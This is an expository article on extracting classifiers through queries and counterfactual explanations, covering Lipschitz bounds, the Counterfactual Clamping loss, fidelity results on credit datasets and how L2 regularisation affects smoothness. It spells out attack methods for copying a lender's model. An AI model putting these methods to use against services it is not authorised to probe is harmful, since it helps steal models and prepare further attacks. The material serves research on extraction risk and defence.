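# How a classifier's Lipschitz constant affects the reconstruction of its decision boundary

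## Decision boundaries, model extraction and the Lipschitz constant

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. A model's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, reported that classifiers, the models that sort inputs into classes, are easier to extract when they are smoother, meaning that they have smaller Lipschitz constants.

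### A loan classifier and its boundary

Suppose that a bank decides on small loans with a classifier that takes two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and existing debt. The bank rescales both so that they run from 0 to 1. An income of 0.3 then stands for $30,000 on a scale that ends at $100,000, and a debt of 0.6 stands for $30,000 on a scale that ends at $50,000. The classifier first computes a score, which is known as the logit:

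logit = 6 × income − 8 × debt + 1

A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the logit into a probability. The bank approves the loan if that probability is at least 0.5. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.6 has a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12, so the bank refuses the loan.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it lies where the probability is 0.5 and the logit is therefore zero. In the loan example, it is the straight line debt = 0.125 + 0.75 × income, which crosses the square of possible applicants from left to right through its centre. The bank approves everyone on or below the line and refuses everyone above it. With d inputs instead of two, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and in a neural network it usually bends.

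### Extraction by query

The target model is the classifier that the attacker can query but not inspect, here the bank's. The surrogate model is the attacker's copy of it. A query is one input sent to the target. In the simplest attack, the attacker sends the target a few hundred inputs, records the class it returns for each, and trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the target labels the data instead of a human. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that commercial services often charge by the query. The number of queries is therefore the natural measure of how hard a model is to extract.

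How much an attacker learns from one query depends on what the service returns. Dissanayake and Dutta assume that it returns only the predicted class, not the probability. Even so, an attacker who guesses that the bank's boundary is a straight line needs very few queries. Along the left edge of the square, where income is 0, the bank approves at debt 0 and refuses at debt 1, so the boundary crosses the edge between them. A query at the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and seven such halvings locate it to within 0.01. The same search along the right edge finds a second crossing, and the line through both closely matches the boundary. This takes 18 queries in total, including the four corners.

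A copy of this kind reproduces the target's behaviour but not necessarily its internal parameters. Matching behaviour is the sensible goal for neural networks because queries cannot determine the parameters exactly. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) show this in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions with any set of queries. At best, the attacker can build a surrogate that agrees with the target on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction.

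### Fidelity and accuracy

Most attacks fall short of full agreement, and fidelity measures how far. It is the share of inputs in some reference set on which surrogate and target predict the same class. Write m for the target, m̃ for the surrogate and D for a reference set of |D| inputs. Then

Fid(m̃) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[class of m̃(x) = class of m(x)]

where the sum runs over every input x in D, and the bracket counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they do not. Dissanayake and Dutta take this definition from Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*.

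If the reference set covers the square of loan applicants evenly, fidelity is the share of the square's area where the surrogate and the bank's model agree. If the surrogate's boundary runs parallel to the bank's but 0.05 higher on the debt axis, the two models disagree only in the strip between the lines. That strip has an area of 0.05, so the fidelity is 95%. To raise it, the attacker has to bring the two boundaries closer together. The surrogate's exact outputs far from the boundary don't affect fidelity as long as it assigns the same class as the bank's model.

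Real applicants do not cover the square evenly, and a different reference set can give a different fidelity figure for the same surrogate, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the reference set. Dissanayake and Dutta report fidelity on two reference sets for the Adult Income data, which are 1994 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Surrogates trained with Aïvodji and colleagues' method on 400 queries agreed with the target on 91% of held-out real records but on only 84% of evenly spread artificial ones.

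Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares predictions with the truth, in this case whether the borrower repaid. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about two of ten past borrowers. A surrogate that matches the model on all ten has a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of 80%, because it has copied both mistakes. A surrogate with an accuracy of 100% disagrees with the model about those two borrowers, so its fidelity is 80%. Liang and colleagues found a similar difference when they extracted commercial services that classify facial expressions. Of the image collections they used to attack Amazon's service, the one that gave the highest fidelity also gave the lowest accuracy. Fidelity is the relevant measure here because the question is how well an attacker can recover a boundary, including any errors in it.

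### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have led to approval, by giving an input near the queried one that the target puts in the other class. In Dissanayake and Dutta's example, the applicant is told to increase their income by 10K to qualify for the loan. One reason for lenders to give such advice is that it tells applicants what to change, which the literature calls recourse. Another is regulation. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) credit the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with helping to make explanations an urgent need.

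The closest counterfactual has the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the queried input. For the applicant at income 0.3 and debt 0.6, it lies at income 0.42 and debt 0.44, a distance of 0.2. In dollars, the applicant would have to earn $12,000 more and owe $8,000 less. Other counterfactuals are farther away but may be more practical. The applicant could also reach the boundary by paying debt down to 0.35 with income unchanged, a distance of 0.25, or by raising income to 0.63 with debt unchanged.

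Counterfactuals help an attacker as well as the applicant, because each one lies on or near the decision boundary. The closest counterfactual also gives the boundary's direction, since Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, for any differentiable boundary, the line from the queried input to its closest counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary. An attacker who knows that the bank's model is linear can therefore draw the entire boundary from the one pair above, as the line through (0.42, 0.44) perpendicular to the step from the input to that point. The search along the edges took 18 queries to approximate the same line. The gain is smaller on a curved boundary, because each closest counterfactual gives the boundary's position and direction at only one point.

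Lenders would normally give such advice only to the people they turn down, so Dissanayake and Dutta concentrate on one-sided counterfactuals, which are given only for inputs with the unfavourable prediction. They argue that this case is more common than the two-sided one and harder for the attacker. They also note that practical methods for generating counterfactuals often return points that are close but not the closest, some of them well inside the approved region. The line from the input to such a point no longer meets the boundary at a right angle, but the point still gives some information about where the boundary is.

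### Reasons for extracting a model

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief copies a good model to avoid much of the expense of training one, which takes data, expertise and computing time. An attacker doing reconnaissance uses full access to the weights of a faithful surrogate to prepare attacks on the original, such as inputs that provoke errors or tests of whether a given person's record was in the training data.

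The most prominent cases in 2026 involve language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say this practice makes development faster and cheaper, and Anthropic adds that the resulting copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Because these campaigns copy systems that write text, they help explain why companies extract models, but not the geometry of a classifier's decision boundary.

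Extraction can also help the people a model judges. Dissanayake and Dutta mention applicants who pool what they know about past decisions, train a surrogate, and estimate their own chances before giving a lender their details. This is useful when attempts are limited or when, as with credit cards, applying can lower the applicant's credit score.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the smallest number γ for which

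|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ γ × ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between them. If a classifier's probability has the constant 2.5 and is 0.5 at some input, then at any input within a distance of 0.1 it must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With a constant of 1 the range would narrow to between 0.4 and 0.6. "Smooth" is used here in that sense, of a small constant, and not in the mathematician's sense of a function that one can differentiate many times.

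For a differentiable function on a convex region, such as the square of loan applicants, the Lipschitz constant equals the steepest slope in the region. For example, suppose there is one input x and the probability of approval is σ(10(x − 0.5)), which puts the decision boundary at x = 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). These two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are one half, which happens only at z = 0. The sigmoid's steepest slope is therefore 1/4. By the chain rule, the slope of the approval probability is ten times the slope of the sigmoid at z = 10(x − 0.5), so its maximum is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, at the decision boundary.

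| x | Logit | Probability | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The Lipschitz constant of the probability is therefore 2.5. The logit, 10(x − 0.5), has slope 10 everywhere, so its constant is 10. Both numbers describe the same model, so a reported constant means little unless the reader knows which output it refers to. The probability's constant is never more than a quarter of the logit's.

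The loan classifier with two inputs has the same constants. Its logit rises by 6 per unit of income and falls by 8 per unit of debt, so its slope in the steepest direction is √(6² + 8²) = 10. That direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and the closest counterfactual lies along it. As an applicant moves in that direction, the predicted probability of approval takes the values in the table, such as 0.5 at the boundary and 0.73 at a distance of 0.1 inside the approved region.

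The last column of the table shows that the global constant can describe most of the range poorly. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity taken over a small neighbourhood. Between x = 0.85 and x = 0.95 it is 0.28, about a ninth of the global constant. Dissanayake and Dutta use a local condition in their theory, which is that every input has a neighbourhood in which the inequality holds for some γ. A related quantity, the boundary slope, is how fast the output changes as an input crosses the decision boundary. In the loan example it equals the global constant, 2.5, because the model is steepest at the boundary, but a network that bends can be steepest somewhere else.

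If smoother targets are easier to extract, then for a given number of queries the surrogate should reach a higher fidelity when the target has a smaller Lipschitz constant. Dissanayake and Dutta support this claim with a bound on the difference between the target's and surrogate's outputs, which grows with the sum of their Lipschitz constants. They also ran an experiment in which they changed the target's constant through L2 regularisation, a training penalty on large weights.

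## How a small Lipschitz constant bounds the copy's error

The bound holds because two functions that have the same value at one point, and that both change slowly, cannot differ much at nearby points. In model extraction, the two functions are the target and the surrogate, and they agree at the counterfactuals.

### Agreement at one counterfactual

Let w be a counterfactual at which both models give the same probability, so that m̃(w) = m(w), and let x be any other input. Because the two values at w are equal, subtracting one and adding the other changes nothing:

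|m̃(x) − m(x)| = |(m̃(x) − m̃(w)) + (m(w) − m(x))|

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. The right-hand side is therefore at most

|m̃(x) − m̃(w)| + |m(w) − m(x)|

Each term now compares one model with itself at two inputs, which is exactly what a Lipschitz constant limits. With γ_m for the target's constant and γ_m̃ for the surrogate's, the result is

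|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ (γ_m + γ_m̃) × ‖x − w‖

If the classifier and its copy both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and x lies 0.1 from the counterfactual, their probabilities at x differ by at most 0.2. If both constants are 0.5, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

The bound adds the two constants because, in the worst case, one model's output rises from w as fast as its constant allows while the other's falls as fast as its own allows. This rarely happens with a surrogate that has learned anything useful. If both outputs rise from w to x, the difference is at most the larger constant times the distance, which is half the bound when the constants are equal.

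An earlier poster by Dissanayake and Dutta, *Model Extraction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, gave the bound as 2γ‖x − w‖, with a single γ for both models. When the two models' constants are equal, this is the same as the bound that uses their sum. When they differ, γ has to be the larger constant, so the poster's bound is looser. For a target with constant 0.5 and a surrogate with constant 2, the poster's bound is 4 times the distance, and the bound using the sum is 2.5 times the distance.

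A smoother target alone lowers the sum only a little. If the target's constant falls from 1 to 0.5 while the surrogate's stays at 2, the sum falls from 3 to 2.5, or by a sixth. Halving the target's constant halves the bound only if the surrogate's constant halves too, and that depends on how the attacker trains the surrogate. A surrogate that closely fits a smooth target may well be smooth too, but the theory does not guarantee it.

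### Counterfactuals along the whole boundary

A single counterfactual limits the error only in its own surroundings, so the attacker needs many of them, spread along the boundary. Corollary 3.11 in Dissanayake and Dutta assumes that the counterfactuals form a δ-cover, which means that every point of the target's decision boundary lies within a distance δ of at least one of them. Applying the inequality to each boundary point x and its nearest counterfactual gives

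|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ (γ_m + γ_m̃) × δ

The target's probability on its own boundary is 0.5, so if both constants are 1 and δ is 0.05, the surrogate's probability there must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This limits the surrogate's output on the target's boundary but not the distance between the two boundaries.

The corollary needs local Lipschitz continuity rather than a small global constant, because the constants only have to hold on the short lines between boundary points and their nearest counterfactuals. Steepness far from a network's boundary therefore doesn't loosen the bound. This doesn't help with the bank's model, whose slope is greatest at the boundary. The theory also doesn't cover some models. Dissanayake and Dutta mention decision trees, whose output can jump at a threshold, so no finite constant works there.

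How many queries does a δ-cover take? Dissanayake and Dutta answered this in the poster for targets with a convex approved region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside the region. Picture such a region inside the square of applicants. The attacker places queries at regular intervals along the four sides of the square and asks for the closest counterfactual of each. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex region never takes them farther apart, so queries that are closely spaced on the sides produce counterfactuals at least as closely spaced on the boundary. With d inputs, the number of queries is

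2d × (√(d−1)/δ − 1)^(d−1)

rounded up. For two inputs and δ = 0.1, that makes nine queries on each side of the square and 36 in total. For three inputs it is already 1,037.

### From a cover to a grid of cells

Theorem 3.10 drops the assumption that the counterfactuals cover the boundary and works out how likely random queries are to produce enough of them. It divides the space of inputs, in which every feature runs from 0 to 1, into equal cells of side ε. Call a cell through which the target's boundary passes a boundary cell. The longest distance inside any cell is its diagonal, √d × ε. If a boundary cell contains a counterfactual at which the models agree, every input x in that cell is within this distance of it, and so

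|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ √d × (γ_m + γ_m̃) × ε

A cell with sides of 0.1 has a diagonal of 0.14 when there are two input features and 1 when there are 100. With 100 features, even two models with Lipschitz constants of 0.5 could differ by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

The theorem covers ReLU classifiers, whose logit is piecewise linear. Dissanayake and Dutta assume that the boundary is straight within each cell it crosses. This fails in cells where the boundary bends, but they argue that these are a negligible share if the cells are small enough. They also describe the models as linear within a boundary cell, although strictly only the logit is linear, not the probability. The argument still holds because the sigmoid only reduces the slope.

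### The probability that every boundary cell has a counterfactual

The attacker chooses the queries but not where the counterfactuals land. Some parts of the boundary are the nearest approved point for many refused applicants, while others are the nearest for very few. Theorem 3.6 takes this into account. It assumes that the attacker draws n queries independently and evenly from the whole input space and that the service returns closest counterfactuals. The probability of success is then at least

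1 − k × (1 − v*)^n

Here k is the number of boundary cells. Each cell has a region of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls in that cell, and v* is the volume of the smallest such region. Since the whole input space has volume 1, a region's volume is also the chance that a random query produces a counterfactual in its cell. With one-sided counterfactuals, a region includes only refused inputs, because approved applicants receive no explanation.

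The formula follows from considering one cell at a time. If a cell's region has volume v, a single query misses it with probability 1 − v, and n queries all miss it with probability (1 − v)^n. Since v is at least v* for every cell, this probability is at most (1 − v*)^n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With k cells, the probability that at least one stays empty is therefore at most k × (1 − v*)^n.

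In Theorem 3.6, success means recovering the boundary exactly, since the position and direction from one closest counterfactual determine a straight piece of the boundary. Theorem 3.10 uses the same probability but requires only that the counterfactual's position is known and that the two models agree there.

Suppose a square of two inputs is divided into 100 cells of side 0.1, a curved boundary passes through 20 of them, and the smallest region fills 1% of the square, so k = 20 and v* = 0.01. For a 95% chance of success, 20 × 0.99^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(400)/(−ln 0.99), or 597 queries. The models' outputs in the boundary cells then differ by at most √2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.28 if both Lipschitz constants are 1, and by at most 0.14 if both are 0.5.

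The number of queries depends much more on the size of the smallest region, v*, than on the number of cells, k. Doubling k to 40 raises the number of queries from 597 to 666, because it grows only with the logarithm of k. Halving v* to 0.005 raises it from 597 to 1,196.

No Lipschitz constant appears in the probability, so a smoother target with the same boundary needs the same 597 queries. Its smoothness only reduces the guaranteed output error. A small constant can still reduce the number of queries indirectly, because an attacker who accepts a fixed output error can use larger cells when the models are smoother. The boundary then crosses fewer cells, and the regions of those cells are usually larger.

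The bank's straight boundary shows how strong this indirect effect can be. The line crosses 14 cells of side 0.1. The smallest region, with a volume of 0.0104, belongs to the cell at the left edge of the square, where few refused applicants have their closest counterfactual. The formula gives 539 queries because it assumes that every cell's region is this small. If the sum uses the actual volume of each region, about 325 queries are enough.

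But the probability in the bank's model has a Lipschitz constant of 2.5. If the surrogate is equally steep, the bound on the error is √2 × (2.5 + 2.5) × 0.1 = 0.71. This bound is uninformative on the boundary, where the target's probability is 0.5 and no surrogate can be off by more than 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.28 requires cells of side 0.04. The line crosses 43 of these, the smallest region has a volume of 0.0006, and the formula gives about 11,200 queries.

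All these numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but an attacker may need far fewer. An attacker who knows that the bank's model is linear needs only one closest counterfactual, and fails only if the bank approves every applicant queried, because approved applicants yield no counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta give the probability of success with n random queries as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the volume of the refused region. The bank refuses half of the square, so five random queries give a 97% chance of success.

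For a real network, the attacker can't calculate the number in advance, because k and v* depend on the boundary that the attack is meant to find. Dissanayake and Dutta list the lack of an exact expression for either as a limitation, but they give a range for k, from A/(√2 × ε^(d−1)) to 1/ε^d, where A is the boundary's surface area, or its length if there are two inputs. The bank's line is 1.25 long inside the square, so at ε = 0.1 the range is 9 to 100, and the true value is 14.

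### Boundary shift

Everything so far assumes that the surrogate agrees with the target at the counterfactuals, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Aïvodji and colleagues' method labels each counterfactual "approved" and trains on it like any other example. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) showed that this puts the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place, an error known as decision boundary shift.

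To see why, suppose the bank looks only at income and approves everyone from 0.5 upwards. The attacker queries an applicant with income 0.1, whom the bank refuses, and receives the counterfactual 0.5. A surrogate trained on these two examples separates them most confidently with a boundary about halfway between, at 0.3. It therefore approves everyone between 0.3 and 0.5, whom the bank would refuse. If incomes are evenly spread, its fidelity is only 80%.

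The copy's boundary shifts because the counterfactual lies on the target's boundary, while the refused query can be anywhere on its side and is usually far from the boundary. More queries reduce the shift, since some refused applicants will be close to the boundary, but the attack then takes more resources.

Wang and colleagues remove the imbalance by sending each counterfactual back to the service as a new query. The service returns a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just on the refused side. Training on such pairs places the surrogate's boundary between two points that are both close to the true boundary. This works only if the service also returns counterfactuals for approvals, and a lender that gives one-sided counterfactuals returns them only for refusals.

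### The Counterfactual Clamping loss

Dissanayake and Dutta's attack, Counterfactual Clamping, corrects the shift by changing the surrogate's training loss, without any additional answers from the service. The attacker sends the queries, collects a counterfactual for every refusal, and trains a neural network on the queries and counterfactuals.

Ordinary queries keep the usual loss for classifiers, the cross-entropy. For an input with label y to which the surrogate gives the probability p, it is

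L(p, y) = −y × ln p − (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

For a point with label 1, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the surrogate's predicted probability of label 1. This loss approaches zero only as p approaches 1, so training on a counterfactual with label 1 keeps raising p there after it passes 0.5. This moves the boundary away from the counterfactual, towards the refused queries.

Under Clamping, a counterfactual has the label 0.5 instead, only to mark it as a counterfactual. Its loss depends on a threshold τ, usually 0.5. If p is at or below τ, the loss is L(p, τ) − h(τ), where h(τ) = L(τ, τ), so the loss falls to zero when p reaches τ. If p is above τ, the loss is zero. The poster used the same design with a threshold of 0.6 to allow for counterfactuals slightly inside the approved region.

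The table gives the loss at one counterfactual under three rules. The last column is the cross-entropy with label 0.5, minus a constant so that its minimum is also zero. Subtracting the constant does not affect training.

| Surrogate's probability at the counterfactual | Label 1 | Clamping, τ = 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
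| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |

In the income example, a surrogate with its boundary at 0.3 still has a positive loss at the counterfactual 0.5 under label 1. Moving the boundary up to 0.5 would lower the surrogate's probability there and increase that loss, so training with label 1 doesn't encourage the move. Under Clamping, the boundary can move up to 0.5 without increasing the loss at the counterfactual. Training on the refused queries pushes it in that direction by lowering the probability around them, and the loss at the counterfactual pushes it back only once it passes 0.5.

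However, the loss works from one side only, as Dissanayake and Dutta also put it in their conference slides. It prevents the surrogate from refusing a counterfactual but not from approving it with great confidence. If the target's probability at w is 0.5 and the surrogate's is 0.9, the loss is zero even though the models differ by 0.4. Theorem 3.10 requires them to be equal. Without that equality, the triangle inequality gives a weaker result:

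|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ (γ_m + γ_m̃) × ‖x − w‖ + |m̃(w) − m(w)|

More queries reduce the first term by bringing x and w closer together, but they do not necessarily reduce the second. The theorem therefore motivates the loss but does not guarantee that surrogates trained with that loss have a small error, however small their Lipschitz constants are.

One practical reason for giving up exact agreement is that the attacker sees only the predicted class, not the target's probability at a counterfactual. That probability is close to 0.5 if the service returns the closest counterfactual, but Dissanayake and Dutta compared six ways of generating counterfactuals and found that the other five often return points farther inside the approved region. Forcing the surrogate's probability to 0.5 at such a point would draw its boundary too far into that region. Dissanayake and Dutta also tried the loss in the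 table's last column, and it performed poorly compared with Clamping.

Clamping tolerates such points better, but not always. Dissanayake and Dutta tested the six generators on HELOC, a dataset of applications for credit secured on a home. With 200 queries and near-closest counterfactuals, surrogates trained with Clamping agreed with the target on 96% of held-out records, compared with 93% for surrogates that treated counterfactuals as ordinary approved examples. With C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate realistic counterfactuals, the figures fell to 82% and 78%. On evenly spread artificial inputs, Clamping did worse with this generator, with 78% agreement compared with 85% when counterfactuals were treated as ordinary approved examples.

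### Fidelity with 400 queries

The main comparison uses near-closest counterfactuals, 400 queries and four datasets: HELOC, Adult Income, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and DCCC (records of credit card customers, used to predict default). The targets are neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Some surrogates have the same layers, and others add a third hidden layer of 5 units to represent an attacker who does not know the target's architecture. The table gives the average fidelity in per cent over 100 repetitions.

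| Dataset | Reference set | Same layers, ordinary labels | Same layers, Clamping | Extra layer, ordinary labels | Extra layer, Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | held-out records | 91 | 94 | 91 | 94 |
| Adult Income | evenly spread | 84 | 91 | 84 | 90 |
| COMPAS | held-out records | 92 | 96 | 91 | 96 |
| COMPAS | evenly spread | 94 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| DCCC | held-out records | 89 | 99 | 90 | 97 |
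| DCCC | evenly spread | 95 | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| HELOC | held-out records | 91 | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| HELOC | evenly spread | 92 | 94 | 91 | 93 |

Clamping has the higher average fidelity in 14 of the 16 comparisons and ties in the other two. The largest gain is on the held-out DCCC records when the copy has the same layers as the original. Fidelity, the share of customers on whom the two models agree, rises there from 89% to 99%, and its variation between repetitions falls from 8.9 points to 0.9. The other gains are smaller and less certain. On the held-out Adult records, for example, fidelity improves by 3 points but varies by 3.2 points under either method. Knowing the architecture makes little difference, since the extra layer lowers Clamping's fidelity by at most 2 points.

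These figures are good evidence that how the attacker uses counterfactuals matters, but the comparison does not vary the Lipschitz constant, so it does not test the constant's role.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results for Clamping in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*. They argue that a neural-network surrogate overfits when queries are few. Their method represents each class by a prototype, a kind of average of its examples and the counterfactuals, and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer prototype. With 400 queries on DCCC, they report 95% fidelity for their method and 89% for Clamping. Dissanayake and Dutta's figure for Clamping is 10 points higher. Part of that gap could come from the target models, which are logistic regressions rather than neural networks in Zhao, Cao and colleagues' experiments.

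The comparison itself is also open to doubt. For the ordinary-label method, the averages and variations that Zhao and colleagues report at 500 queries are identical to Dissanayake and Dutta's at 400 queries on all four datasets. The variations for Clamping also match. For both methods, every average Zhao and colleagues report falls by exactly 2 points with each 100 fewer queries. Independent experiments on different targets would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain it. Their concern about overfitting is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

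## How L2 regularisation changes the Lipschitz constant

Dissanayake and Dutta changed their targets' Lipschitz constants only indirectly, by varying the strength of the L2 penalty. A stronger penalty lowers an upper bound on the constant, but the constant can be far below that bound. In networks with normalisation layers, the connection between the penalty and the constant is much weaker.

### The penalty and the size of the weights

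With L2 regularisation, training minimises the sum

E + λ × S

where E is the ordinary training loss, S is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. A network keeps the weights of each layer in a matrix. The Frobenius norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so S is also the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers.

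The penalty adds 2λw to the gradient for each weight w. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, every step therefore multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ, in addition to the change that reduces the training loss. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, that factor is 0.998. The method is also called weight decay because of this repeated shrinking.

A larger coefficient cannot lead to a larger S, provided that training finds the true minimum. Suppose that λ₁ is smaller than λ₂, and that the best weights under each have the training losses E₁ and E₂ and the sums of squares S₁ and S₂. Each set of weights is the best for its own coefficient, so

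E₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁S₂ and E₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)S₂ ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)S₁, so S₂ is at most S₁. Training a neural network rarely finds the exact minimum, so in practice this result usually holds but is not guaranteed.

The penalty works against the training loss, which usually favours larger weights. Take a classifier with one input x and the logit w(x − 0.5), and train it on one refused applicant at x = 0 and one approved applicant at x = 1. Any positive w classifies both correctly, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as w grows, because the predictions become more confident. Without a penalty, w would grow without limit, and so would the Lipschitz constant. With a penalty, w settles where the two gradients cancel:

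½ × σ(−w/2) = 2λw

A coefficient of λ = 0.00017 gives w = 10. Halving w to 5 requires λ = 0.0038, about 23 times as large, and halving it again requires λ = 0.022, about six times as large as the second value. The Lipschitz constant of the probability is w/4, so it falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.625. Even in this small model, the change in λ alone is a poor predictor of the change in the constant.

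### From the weights to the Lipschitz constant

The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so the spectral norm is never more than the Frobenius norm. A matrix with singular values 4 and 3 has a spectral norm of 4 and a Frobenius norm of √(16 + 9) = 5.

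L2 regularisation penalises the Frobenius norm of a weight matrix, which can fall without any change in the spectral norm. For example, if a matrix had singular values 4 and 3 and training reduced the 3 to 1, the squared Frobenius norm would drop from 25 to 17, but the matrix could still stretch a vector by a factor of 4.

Now follow two inputs through a ReLU network. Each layer multiplies both by its matrix W and adds the same constants, which cancel in the difference, so the distance between them grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖₂. The ReLU then cannot increase this distance. Two positive values stay as far apart as they were, and two negative values both become zero. If one is positive and the other negative, the negative one moves up to zero and so comes closer to the other. After L layers, the distance has grown by a factor of at most

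‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂

This product is therefore an upper bound on the logit's Lipschitz constant. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, a quarter of the product is an upper bound on the probability's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) gives the product bound for every activation function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It treats the sigmoid's constant as 1, so its bound for the probability is valid but four times as large as necessary.

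The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means connects this product to the penalty. It says that the product of L non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power L. Applied to the squared Frobenius norms, which add up to S, it gives

‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F ≤ (S/L)^(L/2)

The exponent is L/2 because S is a sum of squares. The bank's loan classifier has a single layer with the weights 6 and −8, so S is 100 and the bound is √100 = 10. This bound equals the logit's Lipschitz constant, so for a linear model the penalty acts on the constant itself. Dissanayake and Dutta's targets with two hidden layers have three weight matrices, so halving S divides the bound by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

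In a deep network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is very sensitive to modest changes in the weights. Four matrices with a spectral norm of 3 give a product of 3⁴ = 81. If each norm shrinks by 20%, the product falls to 2.4⁴, or about 33, and the Lipschitz bound for the probability falls from about 20 to 8. With ten layers, the same 20% reduction would leave 11% of the original product.

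### Why the product overestimates the constant

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if the output direction each layer stretches most lines up with the input direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while the second layer triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9. But each coordinate is tripled only once, so the distance between two inputs grows by at most a factor of 3.

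Scaman and Virmaux calculated how large this effect can be in wide networks. If one direction dominates in each layer and these directions are random, each activation layer reduces the possible stretch by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product would be about 100 times too large. Trained layers are not random, so Scaman and Virmaux also measured the effect in networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, few enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. The table includes their own bound, SeqLip, which accounts for how well neighbouring layers line up.

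| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With four layers, the product of spectral norms is five times the grid-search value. With ten layers, it is over 1,000 times the grid-search value, and the product of Frobenius norms is over 400,000 times that value. The product can also rank two networks in the wrong order, since it more than doubles between five and seven layers while the grid-search value falls slightly.

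These networks differ in depth. The product may be more reliable for comparing targets that differ only in λ, because they have the same number of layers. The comparison would be exact if a stronger penalty multiplied all four matrices of a ReLU network without biases by 0.8 and changed nothing else. Every logit would then shrink to 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its former value, and the true constant would fall by the same factor as the product, however loose the product was. In real training, the directions of the weights change too, so the true constant and the product need not change together.

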